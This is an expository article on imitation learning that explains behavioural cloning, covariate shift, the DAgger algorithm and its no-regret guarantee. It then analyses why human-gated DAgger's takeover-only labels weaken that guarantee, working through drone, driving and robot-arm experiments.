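# Human-gated imitation learning and DAgger's no-regret and covariate-shift guarantees

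## What DAgger proves and what it assumes, 2010 to 2018

Imitation learning methods train a robot or other controller from an expert's behaviour. The expert performs the task, a recording pairs each situation with the action the expert chose, and a learning algorithm fits a policy to those pairs. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The approach suits tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate fairly easily but struggle to program.

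In the simplest version of imitation learning, small errors carry the robot into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to address this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The expert labels the states the learner reaches, and under certain assumptions the total error then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. In a later variant, human-gated imitation, an operator watches the robot and labels only the stretches where they have taken over. Whether the 2011 guarantee covers this variant depends on the details of the proof.

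### Behavioural cloning and covariate shift

Driving has been the standard example since 1989, when Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle from coarse camera images. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) works through a simplified version. A person drives a car around a track in a video game, and the computer stores each screen image with the steering angle. Ordinary supervised learning then fits a function from images to angles, which is called behavioural cloning. The car still leaves the road, even though a simple linear predictor is rich enough for the task. Overfitting is not the cause, because the fitted policy predicts the driver's steering about as well on held-out images as on the training images.

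Suppose a driving policy can only steer left or right, and it picks the wrong one with a small probability ε. One error puts the car slightly off centre, where the camera image looks unlike nearly everything in the training set, because the human kept to the middle of the road. The policy is more likely to make another error on an unfamiliar image, so the car drifts to the edge, where the policy has almost no examples. Recording more laps does little to help, since a competent driver produces more images of the middle of the road.

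Covariate shift is the difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it reaches when run alone. Most supervised learning avoids this problem. A spam filter that misjudges one email, for example, does not change the next one.

A task lasts T steps. Each action has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π over the whole task. The state distribution d_π describes how often each state comes up when π is in control. The true cost of an action, such as its contribution to a crash, is usually unavailable to the learning algorithm, so it uses a surrogate loss ℓ(s, π), which measures the disagreement between π and the expert's policy π* in state s. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the two policies choose different actions and 0 if they agree.

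### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly cloning can go. Let ε be the average 0-1 loss of π on the expert's states. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make an error. With an error rate of ε per step, a run contains about Tε errors as long as the car stays where the expert would have been. The other factor comes from the steps that follow each error. Since ε describes only the expert's states, it doesn't limit how badly the policy behaves after leaving them, and in the worst case the policy incurs the full penalty of 1 at every remaining step. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of lecture notes from a course that Bagnell taught, calculates the total. An error at step t can spoil the T − t steps after it, so the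 sum over all steps is εT(T − 1)/2, which is about half the bound above and still quadratic in T.

The worst case does occur in a 2006 construction by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite. A program predicts a sequence, basing each prediction on the previous output. In training it always receives the correct previous output, but at test time it uses its own. If the sequence has two values and one error makes all later outputs wrong until a second error flips them back, the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. For T = 200 and ε = 0.001, this is 17.7 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.2 if the same program always received the correct previous output.

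The quadratic growth is specific to this setting, with a 0-1 loss and costs capped at 1. Error can grow much faster when actions are real-valued commands, as they often are in robotics, because no fitted policy reproduces them exactly. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a lower bound for one such setting, in which the cloned policy's error compounds as 2 to the power T. Error grows more slowly with discrete actions, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that a different training loss can remove the penalty for long tasks.

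### The DAgger algorithm

Linear growth was possible before DAgger. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper already had a method, forward training, that trains a separate policy for each time step on the states the earlier policies lead to. A task of a thousand steps would need a thousand policies, trained in order. DAgger gets by with one policy, retrained over N rounds:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂_1 from the class Π, the set of policies that the learner can represent.
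2. In round i, form the rollout policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each time step the expert's action drives the robot with probability β_i, and otherwise the learner's action does.
3. Run π_i for one or more trajectories of T steps.
4. Record the expert's action π*(s) for every state s on those trajectories, whichever of the two was driving.
5. Add these pairs to D and keep all the older ones.
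6. Train the next learner, π̂_(i+1), on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return whichever learner does best in validation.

DAgger differs from behavioral cloning in step 4. The expert gives a preferred steering angle at every moment, and the algorithm stores it as a label but does not necessarily carry it out. If the learner has drifted to the edge of the road, the dataset now includes the expert's advice for that position.

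The designer chooses the mixing probabilities β_i in advance. Usually β_1 = 1, so the first round is plain cloning and needs no initial policy. After that, β_i may shrink by a constant factor each round or drop immediately to zero.

### The proof

Online learning, the branch of theory behind the proof, concerns algorithms that commit to a choice in each round, then see the loss function for that round, then choose again. The loss functions may change from round to round in any way, even a hostile one. Ross and colleagues cast imitation in this form. Write d_i for the state distribution of the rollout policy π_i, and let the loss function of round i be

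ℓ_i(π) = the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_i.

In this definition, the rollout policy π_i determines the states, and ℓ_i measures how much any policy π disagrees with the expert on them. Because the expert has labelled every state in the rollout, DAgger can estimate ℓ_i for any π, including policies that have not yet been run.

Regret is the gap between what the algorithm lost and what the best single policy would have lost in hindsight. Averaged over rounds,

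(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π̂_i) − min over π in Π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) ≤ γ_N.

An algorithm has no regret if γ_N goes to zero as N grows. The symbol ε_N denotes the second term on the left, the best-in-hindsight loss.

Training on DAgger's aggregated dataset is a form of follow-the-leader, an online learning method that picks in each round the policy with the lowest total loss over all previous rounds. Follow-the-leader has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as sharply as some quadratic function. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give the rate as γ_N = G²(ln N + 1)/(2αN), where α measures the curvature and G is the steepest slope of the loss. Intuitively, after many rounds a new batch is only a small fraction of the data, so the best fit hardly changes. Neural networks do not have convex losses. According to Bagnell,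 the formal results cover only settings with known no-regret learners, such as linear predictors and kernel machines, though DAgger often works well in other settings.

So far the losses refer to the states of the rollout policy, which still contains some of the expert. What matters in the end is the learner alone. Write d̂_i for the states that π̂_i visits by itself. Lemma 4.1 bounds the difference:

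‖d_i − d̂_i‖ ≤ 2Tβ_i.

The distance here is the sum of absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no state in common. With probability (1 − β_i)^T, the coin never selects the expert during a run, so the learner chooses every action. Only the remaining runs, a share of 1 − (1 − β_i)^T, can differ from the learner's own. That share is at most Tβ_i, and the distance on those runs is at most 2, so the total distance is at most 2Tβ_i. The lemma is useful only when β_i is below 1/T, because the distance can never exceed 2 anyway.

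Theorem 4.1 puts the pieces together. Let ℓ_max be the largest possible loss, and let n be the number of early rounds in which β_i is still above 1/T, with β_i never increasing. Then at least one learner π̂ in the sequence has, on its own states, an average loss of at most

ε_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N) · [n + T(βₙ₊₁ + … + β_N)].

The best learner's loss on its own states is at most the average of all the learners' losses, each measured on that learner's own states. By the lemma, each learner's loss on its own states exceeds its loss on the rollout's states by at most 2ℓ_max min(1, Tβ_i). The average loss on the rollout's states is at most ε_N + γ_N, by the definition of regret.

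The last term depends on how quickly β_i decays. Suppose T = 200 and ℓ_max = 1. If β_i starts at 1 and halves each round, it stays above 1/200 for eight rounds, and the term is about 19/N. If the learner acts alone from the second round, the term is 2/N. In both cases it goes to zero as the number of rounds N grows. But if the expert kept controlling 5 per cent of the steps in every round, Tβ_i would stay at 10 and the term would stay at 2, making the bound vacuous because no loss exceeds 1.

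The results above assume unlimited data in each round. With m trajectories per round, Theorem 4.2 adds a sampling error of ℓ_max √(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)), where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. For T = 200, about 240,000 trajectories in total are needed to keep this error below 1/T with 95 per cent confidence. Ross and colleagues expected that a finer analysis could reduce the dependence on T from quadratic to nearly linear.

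### Recoverability, and an example with numbers

Theorem 4.1 bounds disagreement with the expert. To get from there to the cost of the task, one has to know what a disagreement costs. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and leaving the rest of the task to the expert. Recoverability is the smallest number u such that

Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action a and every state the learner can reach. In words, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert acts afterwards. Theorem 2.2 then states that a policy with average loss ε on its own states satisfies

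J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Its proof compares the expert with the learner through a chain of hybrid runs, in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single action, taken in a state the learner has reached. The probability that the learner and the expert choose differently there is at most the loss, and a different choice worsens the result by at most u. Summing over all T steps gives a bound of uTε.

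Duisterhof and colleagues illustrate u with two walks. A misstep on a wide, flat field does almost no harm, so u is small. On a narrow mountain ridge the same misstep may be fatal, and u is about as large as the whole remaining task. The size of u depends on the expert's ability to recover, because u is defined with the expert taking over after the error. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u does not grow with T, but if no one could recover, u is of order T and DAgger's bound is quadratic again.

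Together, the two theorems give the result people usually cite DAgger for. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some learner in the sequence satisfies J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1), where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025), a paper on neural-network controllers with safety guarantees, adapts the bounds from both theorems to its own variant of DAgger.

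Take a loss of ε = 0.001 for both methods and leave out the constant:

| Task length T | Cloning: T²ε | DAgger, u = 2: uTε | DAgger, u = T: uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 400 | 160 | 0.8 | 160 |

At T = 200, the worst possible run scores 200. The cloning bound is 40 and the DAgger bound is 0.4. This comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because the two losses are measured on different states. Cloning's ε is averaged over states the expert visits, while DAgger's is averaged over states its learners visit, which may be harder to label and fit. Even so, with u = 2, DAgger's loss could be a hundred times larger than cloning's, 0.1 against 0.001, before the two bounds were equal.

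### Racing games and a retrieval robot

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space where the kart can fall off at any point. A human supplied the steering labels, and the policy was a linear function of the pixels. The cloned policy did not improve with more data, because the training laps were all much alike. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and its policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. The finite-sample theorem requires far more data than fifteen laps, so it explains why DAgger helped better than it explains how much.

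In the same paper's experiments with Super Mario Bros., cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data contained no examples of getting free. Halving the mixing probability β_i each round did slightly better than dropping it to zero at once, with an average distance per stage of 3,030 compared with 2,980. Reducing it by only 10 per cent a round noticeably delayed learning.

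*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares DAgger with behaviour cloning on the same number of labels, so extra labels cannot explain the difference in success. A policy cloned from 111,555 labels on the teacher's own trajectories succeeded in 78.8 per cent of trials, while DAgger reached 90.7 per cent. Most of DAgger's improvement came in the first round of labels on the learner's states, which raised success from 66.7 to 87.1 per cent. The gains from the two later rounds were too small to distinguish from zero.

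*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning's shortfall grew strongly with task length while DAgger's grew more weakly, and attributes the difference to recoverability. Earlier experiments, with policies that could represent the expert exactly, had found little growth even for cloning. The paper therefore suggests that the deeper cause of compounding error may be a policy class that cannot represent the expert's behavior, more than a shortage of data.

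### What the guarantee needs

Apart from the convex loss, the argument rests on these assumptions:

- The expert gives a correct label in every state that the rollout visits. Otherwise the dataset no longer measures ℓ_i, and training on it is no longer follow-the-leader on the losses in the proof. With a person as the expert this is already doubtful. *HG-DAgger*, which presents the human-gated version of the algorithm, points out that people steer by feedback, and that under DAgger with β_i = 0 they get none, since their actions never reach the robot.
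- The designer sets the mixing probability and drives it to zero. Lemma 4.1 needs a coin whose odds are known and do not depend on the state, and Theorem 4.1 needs those odds to fade.
- Some single policy in Π does well on the pooled states of all rounds, so that ε_N is small. Nobody can check this beforehand, because the pool depends on which learners the algorithm happens to produce.
- The expert can recover cheaply from a single wrong action, so that u is small compared with T.

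DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert alike, regardless of how much they hurt performance. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) addressed this with AggreVaTe, which trains on estimates of how much each action would add to the expert's remaining cost. AggreVaTe requires more computation and data than DAgger.

### Low regret and the last policy

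Theorem 4.1 concerns the best policy in the sequence, or one drawn at random from it. Practitioners usually keep the last policy because it was trained on all the data, and because identifying the best one requires either storing and testing every policy or collecting plenty of data in each round. Cheng and Boots analyzed AggreVaTe, which includes DAgger as a special case, and found that the last policy can be arbitrarily bad.

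Their counterexample has two steps, and the policy takes the same action, a number x, at both. The system starts at state 0, and the first action moves it to state θx, where θ is fixed. The expert's action always equals the current state, and the cost is the squared difference between the second action and the second state. The policy class includes x = 0, which matches the expert exactly. Suppose, however, that θ = 10 and the first policy is x = 1. It reaches state 10, where the expert's label is 10, so the next policy is x = 10. That policy reaches state 100, and averaging the labels 10 and 100 gives x = 55. The next value is 220. Each new policy fits the labels from the states that earlier policies reached, which moves its own second state further away. The cost, 81x², rises from 81 to almost four million by the fourth policy.

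This is consistent with Theorem 4.1. Although a perfect policy exists in the example, no single x fits labels of 10, 100 and 550 at once. The benchmark ε_N is therefore large, and low regret relative to it does not guarantee a good policy.

Cheng and Boots show that the outcome depends on a stability constant, θ = L/α, where α is again the curvature of the loss. L (β in their notation) measures how sharply the loss gradient changes when a small change in the policy shifts the states it visits. If θ is below 1, the policies converge, and the excess loss of the last one shrinks in proportion to N^(2(θ − 1)), which is 1/N for θ = 0.5. For θ = 0.9, a tenfold reduction takes 100,000 times as many rounds. If θ is above 1, the sequence diverges on some problems. A matching lower bound shows that better analysis cannot improve the rate. The benchmark in this result is also easier to satisfy than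 ε_N, because it only requires that for each policy, some member of the class does well on the states that policy visits. It need not be the same member for every policy.

Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, restate the matter in terms of two kinds of regret. DAgger's proof uses static regret, which compares the learners with one fixed policy over all rounds. Dynamic regret compares each learner with the best policy for the states of its own round, so the minimum moves inside the sum:

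static: Σ ℓ_i(π̂_i) − min over π of Σ ℓ_i(π)

dynamic: Σ [ℓ_i(π̂_i) − min over π of ℓ_i(π)]

In the driving example, a policy with low static regret may be good at following the lane, which makes up most of the data, but bad at avoiding collisions. The pooled data may also contain states that only the poor early policies visited, and these count towards the benchmark even though they are irrelevant to how the final policy drives. Low dynamic regret would exclude such cases, but no algorithm can achieve it against arbitrary loss functions. DAgger's average dynamic regret does go to zero if θ is below 1. Even then, each policy is only close to the best in its class on the states it visits, so its loss can still be high if the class is weak.

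A designer can restore stability by adding a regularising term to the loss, for instance by keeping a share of ordinary expert demonstrations in the training objective. With enough weight on that term, the last policy converges and its guarantee worsens only by a constant factor. Leaving the expert partly in control during rollouts also stabilises training in theory, but the drawbacks are far greater. By Cheng and Boots's lemma, when θ = 1.5 and T = 200, the expert would need to drive 99.5 per cent of the steps in every round, and at that level the penalty for the expert's presence is already at its maximum.

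## Takeover-only labels and the steps of the proof they affect, 2017 to 2019

DAgger's proof assumes an expert who can give the right action in any state the learner reaches. A planning program can do this on request, but a person whose joystick has no effect on the robot often cannot. Someone also has to stop the learner from crashing in the early rounds. By 2019, these two problems had led several groups to a different protocol, in which the operator takes control of the robot and provides labels only while in control.

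### Labels from people who are not in control

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small quadrotor to fly between trees. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and the learner set its sideways velocity from the camera image. After the first round, the learner flew the drone while a pilot used a joystick to show what it should do. The computer recorded the pilot's commands but did not send them to the drone.

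Indoors, three rounds of training were enough for the drone to clear all 11 obstacle layouts without help. When labelling, the pilots could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but without seeing it respond they misjudged how sharply it should turn, and often turned too far. They also lagged because they had to react to movements they had not commanded. The team added a line to the camera image to show where the current command would take the drone, and let the pilots label recordings at a third of normal speed.

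Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) compared this kind of labelling with ordinary demonstrations in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster on a table. Each student first drove the arm through 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more for the ordinary method. For DAgger, they watched half-speed videos of 40 attempts by the learner, in two rounds, and used a mouse to enter the motion the arm should have made. The policies trained on demonstrations succeeded in about 60 per cent of trials, and the DAgger policies in about 40 per cent.

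Poor labels are only one possible reason for the gap. The learner's attempts also reached parts of the table where the right action was more complicated, such as backing away or quickly changing direction, so the DAgger policies had harder data to fit. A follow-up test isolates the labels better. Five of the students drove the arm again and then tried to reproduce their own commands with the mouse. The two sets of commands had a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. Some of the mismatch may come from switching to the mouse, but the students had used the same mouse to label for DAgger.

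DAgger's disadvantage disappeared with a simulated expert. On 100 random grid worlds, DAgger did better than demonstrations when the policy was a linear classifier and equally well when it was a deep decision tree. Random errors in 30 per cent of the labels slowed both methods down, but both still reached the expert's performance. Random errors average out over enough data, whereas a pilot's habit of turning too far produces errors in the same direction, which do not average out. Follow-the-leader still has no regret on biased labels, but with human experts DAgger's guarantee already applied to a slightly wrong loss, because the loss measures disagreement with what the person indicated, which may differ from how the same person would drive.

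*RoboCopilot* (2025), a paper on two-armed robots, still describes labelling after the event as quite difficult for people. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) says that corrections made offline can also miss critical timing.

The other obstacle is safety, because DAgger collects labels wherever the current learner goes, and in early rounds the learner can cause collisions. The drone's pilots could therefore take over or force an emergency landing, and the training data left out what would have happened next. In the drone paper, Ross and colleagues argued that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as some learnable policy can keep the drone within the region where the pilot lets it fly. The labels came from that region, so a policy that stays there never reaches an unlabelled state.

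### Human-gated DAgger

To reduce the risk from an unsafe learner, a designer can raise DAgger's mixing probability β_i so that the expert drives more of the steps. But a random draw at each step still decides whether the operator's steering has any effect, and the operator may feel this as a delay in the controls. People tend to overcorrect when controls seem delayed, and aircraft pilots can cause oscillations this way. Setting β_i to 1 avoids the problem but turns DAgger back into behavioral cloning.

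*HG-DAgger* removes the coin. The operator watches the learner drive, takes over when the robot enters a state that looks unsafe, and has sole control until they choose to hand it back. The paper's term for the states that the operator considers safe is the permitted set, P, and it writes the operator's decision as a gate:

g(s) = 1 if s is outside P, and g(s) = 0 if s is in P.

With π_H for the operator's own policy, the rollout policy in round i is

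π_i(s) = g(s) π_H(s) + (1 − g(s)) π̂_i(s),

and the new data are

D_i = {(s, π_H(s)) : s on the rollouts of round i, with g(s) = 1}.

The algorithm adds D_i to all the earlier data, including ordinary demonstrations collected before the first round, and trains the next learner on the combined set.

The rollout policy looks like DAgger's, with g(s) in place of β_i, but the operator sets the gate by judgement, depending on where the robot is. The dataset differs even more, because HG-DAgger discards every state in which g = 0. If the operator takes over for 20 steps of a 200-step lap, the lap yields 20 labels instead of DAgger's 200.

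Treating the gate as a function of the current state is a simplification. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model an operator who adds up the learner's errors over a window of recent steps and takes over when the total passes a threshold, so the same state might lead to a takeover on one lap and not on another. HG-DAgger also relies on an operator who can recognise danger quickly, and the HG-DAgger paper rules out tasks in which people cannot do this.

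The initial demonstrations matter a good deal. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar method for landing a simulated drone on a small platform. Four participants trained policies in three ways: with demonstrations, with takeovers of a policy that started out random, and with demonstrations followed by takeovers. After 20 episodes of training, the combination landed successfully in 90.25 per cent of trials, compared with 76.25 per cent for demonstrations alone, and used 38 per cent fewer labels. Takeovers alone did worst. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to the random starting policy, whose erratic behaviour slowed learning.

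### The driving experiment

The test in *HG-DAgger* uses a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, and the vehicle has to weave between them. The learner receives the vehicle's position, heading and speed, along with the distances to the lane edges and to the next car in each lane, and sets the steering angle and speed. All the methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and added 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in its last round because the learner could by then mostly drive safely without a takeover. DAgger's β started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round.

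In simulation on eight fixed layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning, measured by collisions and road departures per metre. DAgger became erratic in its later rounds. The paper suggests this happened because the driver's steering took effect less and less often as β fell, which may have made the labels worse.

The researchers also trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. In the last column of the table, a lower number means the policy's steering angles were distributed more like a human driver's.

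| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The published rates imply that the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy drove about as far, its lack of collisions is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to three collisions per kilometre. The paper presents the result only as a reason for further testing.

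The experiment also does not test DAgger's guarantee. In the fifth round β was still 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, so the expert drove nearly half the steps. At that value Lemma 4.1 is uninformative for any task of three steps or more. DAgger never reached the stage at which the learner drives mostly alone. The experiment compared two ways of sharing control with a person, and its evidence favours long, uninterrupted takeovers.

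### Regret on the takeover states

*HG-DAgger* contains no theorem, and DAgger's guarantee can't be assumed to carry over to it, despite the similar name and rollout policy. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) points out that learning from takeovers is strictly speaking not DAgger, because the expert labels only the states around predicted failures. The table goes through the proof of Theorem 4.1 under both protocols.

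| Step of the proof | DAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in round i | Covers all states on the rollout | Covers takeover states only |
| Average regret | Goes to zero | Goes to zero, for the takeover loss |
| Distance between the rollout's states and the learner's own | At most 2Tβ_i, with β_i set by the designer | Depends on the operator |
| Loss where the learner kept control | Measured | Never measured |

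Takeover-only labels are not enough to estimate DAgger's loss ℓ_i. They yield only the gated loss,

ℓᵍ_i(π) = the average of g(s) ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_i,

which counts disagreements in takeover states and ignores them everywhere else. Retraining on the pooled takeovers is follow-the-leader on these losses. The no-regret result holds for any sequence of suitably convex losses, so it applies here too. Rare takeovers make the gated loss flatter, which weakens its convexity, but they reduce its slopes in the same proportion, and the average regret still goes to zero.

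Two details of the driving experiment change the weights but not the argument. Most rounds continued until they had produced 2,000 labels, no matter how rare takeovers were, so the loss in those rounds was an average over takeover states alone. The initial demonstrations, which still made up at least half of the data at the end, add a term measured on the operator's own states.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) states formally that some learner in the sequence comes close to the best available imitation of the operator's recoveries. It also gives a counterexample showing that this learner can still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding takeovers.

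The regret result guarantees little, as two extreme gates show. If the operator never takes over, g is 0 everywhere, so the gated loss is 0 for every policy and the regret is exactly 0 in every round, however badly the robot drives. If the operator is always in control, every state is a takeover state and the method is behavioural cloning. Its regret also goes to zero, but the bound on its cost remains quadratic in T.

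### The operator has no schedule

The next step in DAgger's proof, Lemma 4.1, bounds the difference between the states visited in the rollout and those the learner would visit alone. It relies on the designer to drive β_i towards zero. HG-DAgger has no such parameter. The operator takes over as often as the learner's driving seems to require, and no schedule phases out the takeovers.

The reasoning behind the lemma also fails. DAgger's coin flip does not depend on the state, so the runs in which it never selects the expert are a fair sample of the learner's own runs. With a human gate, the runs without a takeover are the ones that went well. Suppose a learner would leave the road on 30 laps out of 100, and the operator takes over on exactly those 30. The other 70 laps include no road departures, so anyone who treated them as a fair sample of the learner's driving would conclude that it never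 leaves the road.

Later work recovers a bound from how often the operator takes over, which the designer can observe but not set. Takeovers often become rarer as the learner improves, as in the last round of the driving experiment, but a falling takeover rate does not prove that the learner has improved. Zhu and colleagues point out that operators may come to trust a policy to recover from minor mistakes. In their data collection, operators sometimes waited to see whether the learner would recover, and sometimes failed to react in time.

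Even the labelled states differ from those the learner will reach on its own. When a takeover begins, the robot is in a state that the learner's actions led to. After that, the operator's steering determines which states follow, so the rest of the takeover is an ordinary demonstration with an unusual starting point. A learner that imitates it imperfectly will drift away from the demonstrated recovery, for the same reason that a cloned policy drifts from the middle of the road. DAgger with β_i = 0 avoids this problem because the learner's own actions lead to every labelled state. In HG-DAgger, short takeovers limit the drift because errors have fewer steps over which to accumulate.

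The handover can add to covariate shift. *Compliant Residual DAgger* and *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) warn that an abrupt change of control can create discontinuities in the training data or lead to states unlike those the learner reaches on its own runs.

### Loss on the states without labels

The learner's loss on the rollout's states is the sum of two parts:

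average of ℓ(s, π̂_i) = average of g(s) ℓ(s, π̂_i) + average of (1 − g(s)) ℓ(s, π̂_i).

DAgger's labels cover both parts, while HG-DAgger's omit the second, which is the disagreement between learner and operator in states where the learner kept control. Neither the algorithm nor the designer can compute this disagreement, because nobody records what the operator would have done in those states. Without further assumptions, the only bound on it is the largest possible loss, ℓ_max, multiplied by the share of steps that the learner drove.

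Write εᵍ_N for the gated loss of the best policy in hindsight and γᵍ_N for the average regret on the gated loss. The argument for Theorem 4.1 then shows that at least one learner in the sequence has, on its own states, an average loss of at most

εᵍ_N + γᵍ_N + (average unlabelled loss) + ℓ_max · (average distance between d_i and d̂_i).

The no-regret result still holds, but for a different loss, because γᵍ_N goes to zero only for disagreements in takeover states. Low regret no longer guarantees good performance when the learner runs alone, because that guarantee requires the last two terms to be small, and nothing in the protocol ensures that they are.

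Suppose an operator drives 20 steps of a 200-step lap, and the learner disagrees with the operator in 5 per cent of those 20 states and 10 per cent of the other 180. The labels include one disagreement and miss 18, so the measured loss is 0.005 per step, while the true loss on the rollout is 0.095. With a recoverability of u = 2, using the measured loss in DAgger's bound uTε would give an excess cost of at most 2. The true loss gives 38, before allowing for the states the learner would reach without supervision.

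Missing labels were a smaller problem in the drone experiments. The pilots labelled the states in which the learner was flying and missed the ones that would have followed an averted crash, so fewer labels were missing as the learner got better at avoiding crashes. HG-DAgger labels only takeover states. These become rare as the learner improves and stays inside the permitted set, and eventually nearly all of its remaining loss lies in states without labels, so the argument that preserved the guarantee for the drone does not apply.

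Whether the unlabelled disagreements matter depends on why the operator did not intervene. A driver may leave the learner in control because its line through a bend is as good as their own. The surrogate loss then exaggerates the problem, since it counts harmless differences as errors. But the driver may also have failed to notice that the learner was beginning to drift. HG-DAgger's training data are the same in both cases.

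Cheng and Boots's counterexample showed that low regret can coexist with a bad policy even when every state has a label, but the labels at least make the problem visible. Laskey and colleagues construct an example in which a robot makes three successive left-or-right decisions and the only possible policies are "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the start. With probability 3/4, the robot ends up on the left branch, where the expert goes left twice more. Otherwise, it slips onto the right branch, where the expert goes right twice. "Always left" is the better policy because it disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average, compared with once for "always right".

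Suppose DAgger starts from a single demonstration. With probability 1/4, that demonstration contains two rights and one left, and the first learner is "always right". All its runs take the right branch, where the expert's labels are again one left and two rights, so retraining never changes the policy. Its regret is zero because "always left" would do worse on those states. However, the designer can see from DAgger's labels that the learner makes the wrong choice at the start of every run.

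Takeover-only labels can omit evidence of a learner's mistake. An operator may not think one wrong turn at the start justifies a takeover. If the learner does exactly what the operator would do from there on, the operator never takes over, so the wrong turn goes unrecorded and the gated loss is zero.

Late takeovers make the problem worse because they leave the beginning of an error unlabelled. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the operator steps in just before the impact, the labels show how to avoid a tree at close range, but they may not show how to stay on the path. The researchers also trained a simulated humanoid using a programmed expert with different takeover delays. HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with moderate ones and 3,343 with long ones. Terminations were about three times as common with long delays as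 with short ones. The datasets were all the same size, so the number of labels cannot explain the difference.

Operators can bring some of the earlier states back into the dataset by rewinding the robot. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that buffers the last five seconds of the robot's state. An operator who expects a failure can return the robot to a chosen moment in that window and start the correction before the error has grown. Rewinding does not reach the start of errors that began more than five seconds earlier, and it adds no labels when the operator disagrees with the policy but never takes over.

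*HG-DAgger* also estimates risk indirectly, without labels. The learner is an ensemble of neural networks, and the estimate is the spread of their outputs, which the paper calls doubt. The threshold for acceptable doubt is the average doubt at the last quarter of the operator's takeovers. In simulation, the policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states below the threshold and 7.5 from states above it. Doubt is thus a useful warning of danger, but it measures how much the networks' outputs differ from one another, not from the operator's actions. Networks trained on the same takeovers can all learn the same wrong action, in which case doubt is low even though the unlabelled loss is high.

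## A counterexample and a repaired guarantee, 2020 to 2021

The failures described so far involve an operator who lets a mistake pass or reacts too late. Training only on takeovers can also fail when the operator always takes over promptly. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues made this argument in *Learning from Interventions*, presented at a robotics conference in 2020, and proposed a remedy called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which learns from both takeovers and the periods when the operator leaves the robot alone. The 2021 journal version by Spencer and colleagues includes the proofs and the counterexample mentioned earlier.

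### A guarantee for recoveries only

EIL assumes a simple model of the operator, in which some combinations of state and action are good enough and the rest are not. While the learner stays in the good-enough region, the operator does nothing, even if the operator would act differently. As soon as the learner leaves the region, the operator takes over and steers the robot back. HG-DAgger's permitted set plays the same role but contains only states.

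Corollary 2 in the EIL paper covers training on takeovers alone under this model. In the notation used above for the gated loss, at least one learner in the sequence satisfies

average takeover loss ≤ εᵍ_N + γᵍ_N.

The average covers the takeovers that this same learner triggers, so with enough rounds, some learner copies the operator's recoveries almost as well as the best single policy in hindsight.

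The inequality does not depend on the number of takeovers. A learner can satisfy it even if the human has to take over on every run, provided it has learned to copy what the human does during takeovers.

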